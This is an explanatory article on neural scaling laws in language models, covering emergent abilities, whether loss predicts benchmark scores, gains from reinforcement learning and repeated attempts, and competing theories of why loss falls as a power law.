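In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues offered evidence that some jumps are real. They trained more than 30 models on the same mix of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss did equally well on 12 tests, whatever their size and amount of training. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematics word problems, scores stayed at the level of random guessing until the loss dropped to about 2.2. The threshold remained when Du and colleagues scored the two exam tests by the probability given to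 the right answer, which allows partial credit. The figure of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer.

By November 2026 the evidence favoured a mixed answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers have also seen sharp transitions in continuous measures during single training runs. A jump in the score for fully correct answers still matters to a user who needs a whole sum to be right, even if the underlying progress was smooth.

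A model's score on a multiple-choice test also depends on how much probability it places on each wrong answer, as *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) points out. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a four-option question a probability of 30 percent. It is marked correct if the other three options share the rest equally, but wrong if one of them gets 40 percent. The loss on the right answer is the same in both cases.

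### Poor returns in loss, perhaps large ones in use

In *The Scaling Paradox*, published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that the famous charts make scaling look better than it is. Their axes are logarithmic and cropped so that the line runs from corner to corner, which makes its apparent steepness meaningless. The horizontal axis covers many powers of ten and the vertical axis about half of one. If accuracy is defined as one divided by the loss, the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, which Ord calls poor but predictable scaling.

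The loss can't fall below the floor, so progress is better measured by the distance to the floor than by the distance to zero. Halving the distance to the floor takes about 90 times as much compute along the frontier with Chinchilla's original constants, and about 50 times as much with the refit. Halving the whole loss on OpenAI's line would take a million times as much.

Ord also argues that small reductions in loss may be very valuable. GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and users saw a clear improvement each time. If a model's financial value rises quickly enough with its quality, developers can profit even from very inefficient scaling. Ord presents this as a possibility and gives no revenue figures.

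Because the loss is an average over all tokens, a small drop can reflect a large gain on a few important ones. Suppose one token in a thousand is the crucial step in a piece of reasoning, and a better model raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.9. The loss on that token falls by 2.2, but the average falls by only 0.002. Henighan and colleagues found a similar effect in images. When they trained their image models further to recognise objects, performance improved with model size along a power law, even at sizes where the original loss had almost stopped falling.

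### How well loss predicts test scores

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably with falling loss on only 18 of them (39 percent). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend. The results also depended on the text used to measure loss. On one reading test, models trained on one web collection seemed to improve faster than models trained on another when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web text, but slower when they measured it on computer code.

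In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple were more optimistic. They ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and predicted scores on 12 tests from training compute, without first predicting loss. Their formula is −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy adjusted for guessing and C is training compute. It has no error floor, because a perfect score is possible unless the test contains mistakes. The predictions were off by an average of two percentage points on models with up to 6.7 times more compute than those used for the fit. However, the researchers fitted the formula only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, so their results don't show whether an ability can be forecast before it appears.

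Work from 2026 suggests that much of the disagreement comes from the training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same text have similar abilities at the same loss, even when their designs differ, though loss does not always predict ability and abilities sometimes decline as loss falls. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), runs with different model sizes and ways of stretching a limited dataset all fell on one curve of test performance against loss. A developer can use such a curve to compare two models, but forecasting requires knowing its shape beyond the last measurement. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to make that forecast from a model's past scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve.

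### Gains that the line does not measure

The compute-efficient frontier covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict existing text. A perfect predictor of web text would reproduce common mistakes as often as people make them. Later training can favour correct answers instead. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and the training program adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

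GPT-4's developers used reinforcement learning from human ratings to make it more helpful, but its average score on multiple-choice exams barely changed. By contrast, OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, became more accurate on AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, with more reinforcement learning and also with more computation while answering, which it spent on longer reasoning. Neither kind of gain appears on a chart of pretraining loss. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, has a separate section on reasoning models like o1.

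Ord notes that the charts for o1 also have logarithmic axes, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute again. Pretraining still matters. In the experiments that Wei and colleagues reviewed, asking a model to write out its reasoning improved its results only once it had about 100 billion parameters.

A developer can also let a model try the same problem many times. Krajewski and colleagues found that the chance of at least one correct program rises predictably with the number of attempts, and that extra attempts help more when the model was trained with more compute. The method is most useful where a computer can check each answer, as with code.

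## Is it true that we don't know why?

Researchers have several explanations of why loss follows a power law, but they haven't agreed on one. In April 2024, a few months before the video, the survey *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* described the causes as "poorly understood" and counted at least three competing explanations. Newer theories have predicted some exponents for small language models from measurements of the text. But the slope of the compute-efficient frontier depends on the exponents for both model size and data, and no theory has yet predicted both for a large language model.

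### The data manifold theory

The last part of the video draws on work by Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. Suppose a network has to learn a smooth function of d independent variables, each between 0 and 1. The possible inputs fill a d-dimensional cube. If N small cells with sides of length s fill the same cube, then

N · s^d = 1, so s = N^(−1/d).

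A model that gives one constant value for each cell makes errors proportional to s, because the function can't change much over a short distance. Many neural networks do better than this, because they fit the function with sloping flat pieces. Such a piece can match both the height and the slope of the function, which leaves only an error from its curvature, proportional to s². Squaring the error gives the loss:

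L ∝ (s²)² = s⁴ = N^(−4/d).

Each cell needs a roughly fixed number of parameters, so N can stand for the size of the model. Sharma and Kaplan conjectured that real networks, which don't divide their inputs into a grid, do something equivalent on the data manifold. Under this conjecture, d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. Cross-entropy has the same exponent as squared error because its excess over the irreducible loss grows as the square of small errors in the predicted probabilities.

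Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021) made the matching argument for data in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*. If D training examples are scattered over the d-dimensional manifold, the typical distance from a new point to the nearest example is proportional to D^(−1/d). The same reasoning about smoothness gives L ∝ D^(−4/d). With 1,000 examples, and ignoring constant factors, this distance is 0.001 of the full width on a line, 0.03 on a square and 0.87 in 50 dimensions.

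| | d = 2 | d = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponent, 4/d | 2 | 0.08 |
| Effect of ten times the parameters on loss above the floor | 99 percent lower | 17 percent lower |
| Increase in parameters needed to halve that loss | 1.4 times | about 5,800 times |
| Increase needed to make cells an eighth as wide | 64 times | about 10⁴⁵ times |

The last row shows why progress in high dimensions is slow but lasts a long time. Suppose noise in the data prevents any improvement once the cells are an eighth of their original width. In two dimensions, a model reaches that limit after growing 64-fold, but in 50 dimensions nobody could ever build a model large enough to reach it. This could explain why the curves for language models stay straight over so many orders of magnitude.

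### How well the theory matches experiments

Sharma and Kaplan first tested the theory on artificial tasks in which they controlled d. They trained "student" networks of many sizes to imitate the outputs of a "teacher" network that had random parameters and between 2 and 19 varying inputs. To measure d, they treated the activations of each student's last hidden layer as points and compared the distances from each point to its nearest neighbours, which tend to be almost equal in high dimensions. The measured dimension was very close to 4/α. When they replaced squared error with other powers of the error, the exponent changed as the theory predicted.

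A small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard photo collection, also fit well. Bahri and colleagues found a less clear relation between dimension and the data exponent on standard image collections.

The match was poor for language. GPT-type models had a model-size exponent of 0.076, which implies a dimension of about 53. Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90 in the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Their method becomes unreliable above about 20 dimensions, where it usually underestimates, so the true gap may be larger.

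Some accounts put the implied dimension at about 42, which matches the exponent for data (4/0.095 ≈ 42), whereas 53 comes from the exponent for model size. Both exponents come from fits in which the loss falls to zero. The theory applies only to the loss above the floor, so the exponents from the Chinchilla formula, which includes a floor, are arguably a better choice. Its model-size exponent of 0.34 implies a dimension of only 12, which is much further from the measured value.

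Sharma and Kaplan answer that 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent. A function with a simple structure is easier to learn than a typical function of the same number of variables. For example, if a function of six variables is the sum of two functions of three variables each, a network can learn the two parts separately. Its loss then falls as if d were 3, although the measured dimension is 6. They confirmed this with combined teachers. Language may well have this kind of structure, but the test on language is weak because, with an exponent of 0.076, any measured dimension above 53 would have satisfied the bound.

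Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, reported closer agreement. They proved that the squared error of the best-fitting transformer of a suitable size falls at least as fast as D^(−2/(2+d)), apart from logarithmic factors. This exponent is smaller than 4/d partly because they assumed only that the function has limited steepness, not that it curves smoothly. They then trained 125-million-parameter models on web text, database code and TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The measured data exponents were between 0.10 and 0.15, within 0.02 of the predictions. Predictions for model size were less accurate.

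These results don't confirm the 4/d formula. Havrilla and Liao estimated the dimension of web text at about 16, for which their own formula gives an exponent of 0.11 and 4/d gives 0.25. Sharma and Kaplan found at least 90 dimensions, although both teams examined the last layer of small GPT-style models trained on similar web text. The teams sampled tokens differently and used different estimators. When Sharma and Kaplan took all their tokens from a single passage, they got about 7. Until researchers agree on how to measure d, they can't use it to predict an exponent with much confidence. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) also calls it unclear how such theories carry over to language models.

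### Two kinds of scaling

Bahri and colleagues called the scaling described so far "resolution-limited". It occurs when one resource, such as data, is practically unlimited and the scarce one grows. They distinguished it from "variance-limited" scaling, in which the scarce resource stays fixed and the plentiful one grows. For example, a small model trained on more and more examples approaches the best loss a model of its size can reach. The remaining gap comes from the random choice of examples and shrinks as 1/D, so the exponent is 1 regardless of the data. Experiments with several datasets and network designs closely matched this value.

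Both kinds of scaling can occur in the same system. According to *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), the exponent for the resource that limits performance depends on the data, while the exponent for the other resource is 1. The exponents of language models are far below 1, so theories of language scaling have to explain the resolution-limited kind.

### Learning one skill at a time

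Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a model learns separate facts and skills, beginning with the most frequently useful. They assumed that the k-th most useful skill matters for a fraction of tokens proportional to k^(−(1+α)). After a model has learned the first n skills, the loss it could still remove comes from all the others:

remaining loss ∝ Σ k^(−(1+α)) over all k > n ≈ n^(−α)/α.

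If every skill uses the same number of parameters, n is proportional to N and the model-size exponent is α. If learning a skill takes a fixed number of relevant examples, rare skills require much larger datasets, and the data exponent is α/(1+α).

To test the mechanism, Michaud and colleagues built a task with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each subtask, the network had to tell whether a particular set of three binary digits contained an odd number of ones. Networks learned each subtask rather suddenly, but the average loss fell smoothly along a power law. The theory therefore allows both abrupt new abilities and a smooth loss curve.

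The evidence from real text is much weaker. In Pythia, a family of openly available language models, the model-size exponent was about 0.083, so skill frequencies should fall with an exponent of 1.083. Michaud and colleagues looked for skills by grouping 10,000 tokens according to how each would change the parameters of the smallest model in training. Some groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell with an exponent of about 1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, so α could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.44. That range includes all the language exponents discussed so far. The loss on most tokens also improved gradually, across several model sizes. Michaud and colleagues wrote that their riskiest assumption was probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

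The predicted relation between the two exponents is easier to check. Havrilla and Liao's formulas imply the same relation.

| Measurements | Model-size exponent | Predicted data exponent | Measured data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2020 | 0.076 | 0.07 | 0.095 |
| Chinchilla, original fit | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, refit | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

Both theories require the data exponent to be the smaller of the two, but it is larger in the first and third rows.

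The skills theory also assumes a power law in the data to explain the one in the loss. Brill tried to remove that assumption in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024). He represented possible inputs as points on a grid and randomly linked neighbouring points, where a link means that the same rule works for both. With few links, the points form many separate clusters. At a critical density of links, the cluster sizes follow a power law, and above it one giant cluster dominates. The separate clusters correspond to Michaud's skills, and the giant one corresponds to Sharma and Kaplan's manifold.

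Brill tested the model on simulated clusters, replacing the neural network with a program that predicts from the nearest known example. The results matched the theory. For data at the critical density, the theory predicts a data exponent of 0.5, well above the two Chinchilla estimates. Brill took the gap to mean that language models could still make better use of their data, but it could equally mean that the theory doesn't describe language.

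### Crowded representations

*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) looks for the cause inside the network. A language model represents each token as a list of m numbers, and m is called the model's width. The width is at most a few thousand, but the vocabulary usually has more than 50,000 tokens, so there are too few independent directions for all of them. The representations have to overlap, which is called superposition, and the overlaps cause errors. When many vectors share m dimensions as evenly as possible, the square of a typical overlap is about 1/m. Doubling the width should therefore halve this part of the loss.

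In a small artificial model, this result held for many patterns of feature frequency. When Liu and colleagues changed the training to discourage superposition, the exponent again depended on the frequencies, as in the skills theory. They also examined four families of language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The squared overlaps fell roughly as 1/m, and the part of the loss that depends on model size fell with an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1. In the Chinchilla models, parameter count grows as width to the power 2.52, so a model-size exponent of 0.35 corresponds to a width exponent of 0.88.

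This is some of the best evidence from full-sized language models, because Liu and colleagues measured both the loss and its proposed cause. But they can't derive the exponent for parameters from the theory alone, because that exponent depends on how developers divide parameters between width and depth. Their theory also doesn't cover the loss due to limited depth or the effect of more data. They expect depth to matter more above 70 billion parameters, where developers have mainly added layers.

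### Predicting the exponent from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, predicted the data exponent from two properties of text. The first is how quickly the next token becomes easier to predict as the preceding text gets longer. With n tokens of context, the uncertainty about the next token exceeds its final level by an amount proportional to n^(−γ). The second is how quickly the statistical connection between two tokens weakens with distance. Its strength is proportional to n^(−β) for tokens n places apart.

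A training set of D tokens gives only a noisy estimate of these connections, with random errors proportional to D^(−1/2). A connection is detectable only if it is stronger than the noise. The longest useful context, n*, is therefore the distance at which the two are equal:

(n*)^(−β) = D^(−1/2), so n* = D^(1/(2β)).

If a model quickly learns to use everything within this distance, its loss above the floor is proportional to (n*)^(−γ), which gives

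L − L∞ ∝ D^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, so the predicted data exponent is 0.185. At these values, doubling the useful context takes about 3.4 times as much text and removes a fifth of the loss above the floor. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, γ was 0.265 and β was 0.94, so the predicted exponent is 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the losses of small transformers trained on different amounts of the text. The curves for different context lengths also fell roughly onto a single curve when rescaled using γ and β, which is a more demanding test than matching one slope.

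Cagnetta and colleagues' theory predicts the exponent from text statistics without an adjustable constant, a clear advantage over theories that rely on an uncertain dimension or an assumed distribution of skills. The prediction still depends partly on trained models, because nobody can count every long sequence of tokens directly and the team had to estimate γ from the losses of trained networks. Several types of model, including one that wasn't a neural network, gave consistent results. However, Havrilla and Liao measured an exponent no higher than 0.15 for TinyStories, so the two teams' measurements of the same stories differ, and each theory fits its own team's measurement.

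In the experiments, the useful context grew to only a few tens of tokens, while commercial models train on trillions of tokens and can read more than 100,000 at once. On Wikipedia, the connections weakened in two stages, and the prediction uses only the first. Cagnetta and colleagues left open whether the theory holds at commercial scale.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) starts from a simpler fact about language. Under Zipf's law, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank in a list of the most common words. Under certain assumptions, this implies that a text's vocabulary grows as a power law of its length. With further assumptions, the text's entropy and then a model's loss follow power laws too. This derivation doesn't explain why entropy in language should behave this way. Power-law scaling also doesn't always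 require a power law in the data, since Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments in which it appeared with artificial data that had no obvious power law.

### Is it a law of nature?

Gunther used his queueing model to argue that the frontier isn't a new law of nature. He calculated a cost for each queue length, which gave a curve with a low point where a congested queue settles. When he rescaled the curve several times by a factor of ten, the low points lay on a power law with an exponent of 0.05. But copies of one curve that differ by fixed scale factors always have their low points on a power law, and the slides don't derive 0.05 from any measurement of text or of a neural network, so the fit doesn't explain the exponent.

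The slope differs between text, images and video, so it isn't a universal constant. There is a good argument that it depends mainly on the data. Natural data contain a few strong patterns and very many weaker ones. Researchers can measure the strengths of these patterns from the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of variables changes together, and the strengths often fall as a power law. A network tends to learn the strongest patterns first, and it learns more of the weaker ones with more parameters or more training. In the simple linear models that Bahri and colleagues analysed, the exponent of the loss follows directly from how fast these strengths fall. They also found that adding noise to images changed the exponent of an image classifier, but merging the categories it had to recognise did not.

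The network still matters, because transformers have a steeper line than LSTMs trained on the same text, and the data can't explain that difference. Cagnetta and colleagues expect many deep networks to share an exponent on the same text, and shallow ones to do much worse. The claim that the data determines scaling is therefore most plausible among networks that already learn well from it.

Even a complete explanation of the power law wouldn't explain why a lower loss makes a model more capable. Bahri and colleagues obtained power laws from models that only adjusted the weights on a fixed set of random features. In principle, someone could generate meaningless data with the same covariance pattern as language, and a model trained on it could improve along a similar curve without learning to reason or write code. Covariance describes only pairs of variables, so it misses the relations among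 many variables that grammar and arithmetic depend on. Covariance may not be enough to explain the exponent for language either, because γ in Cagnetta and colleagues' theory depends on everything the preceding text reveals about the next token.
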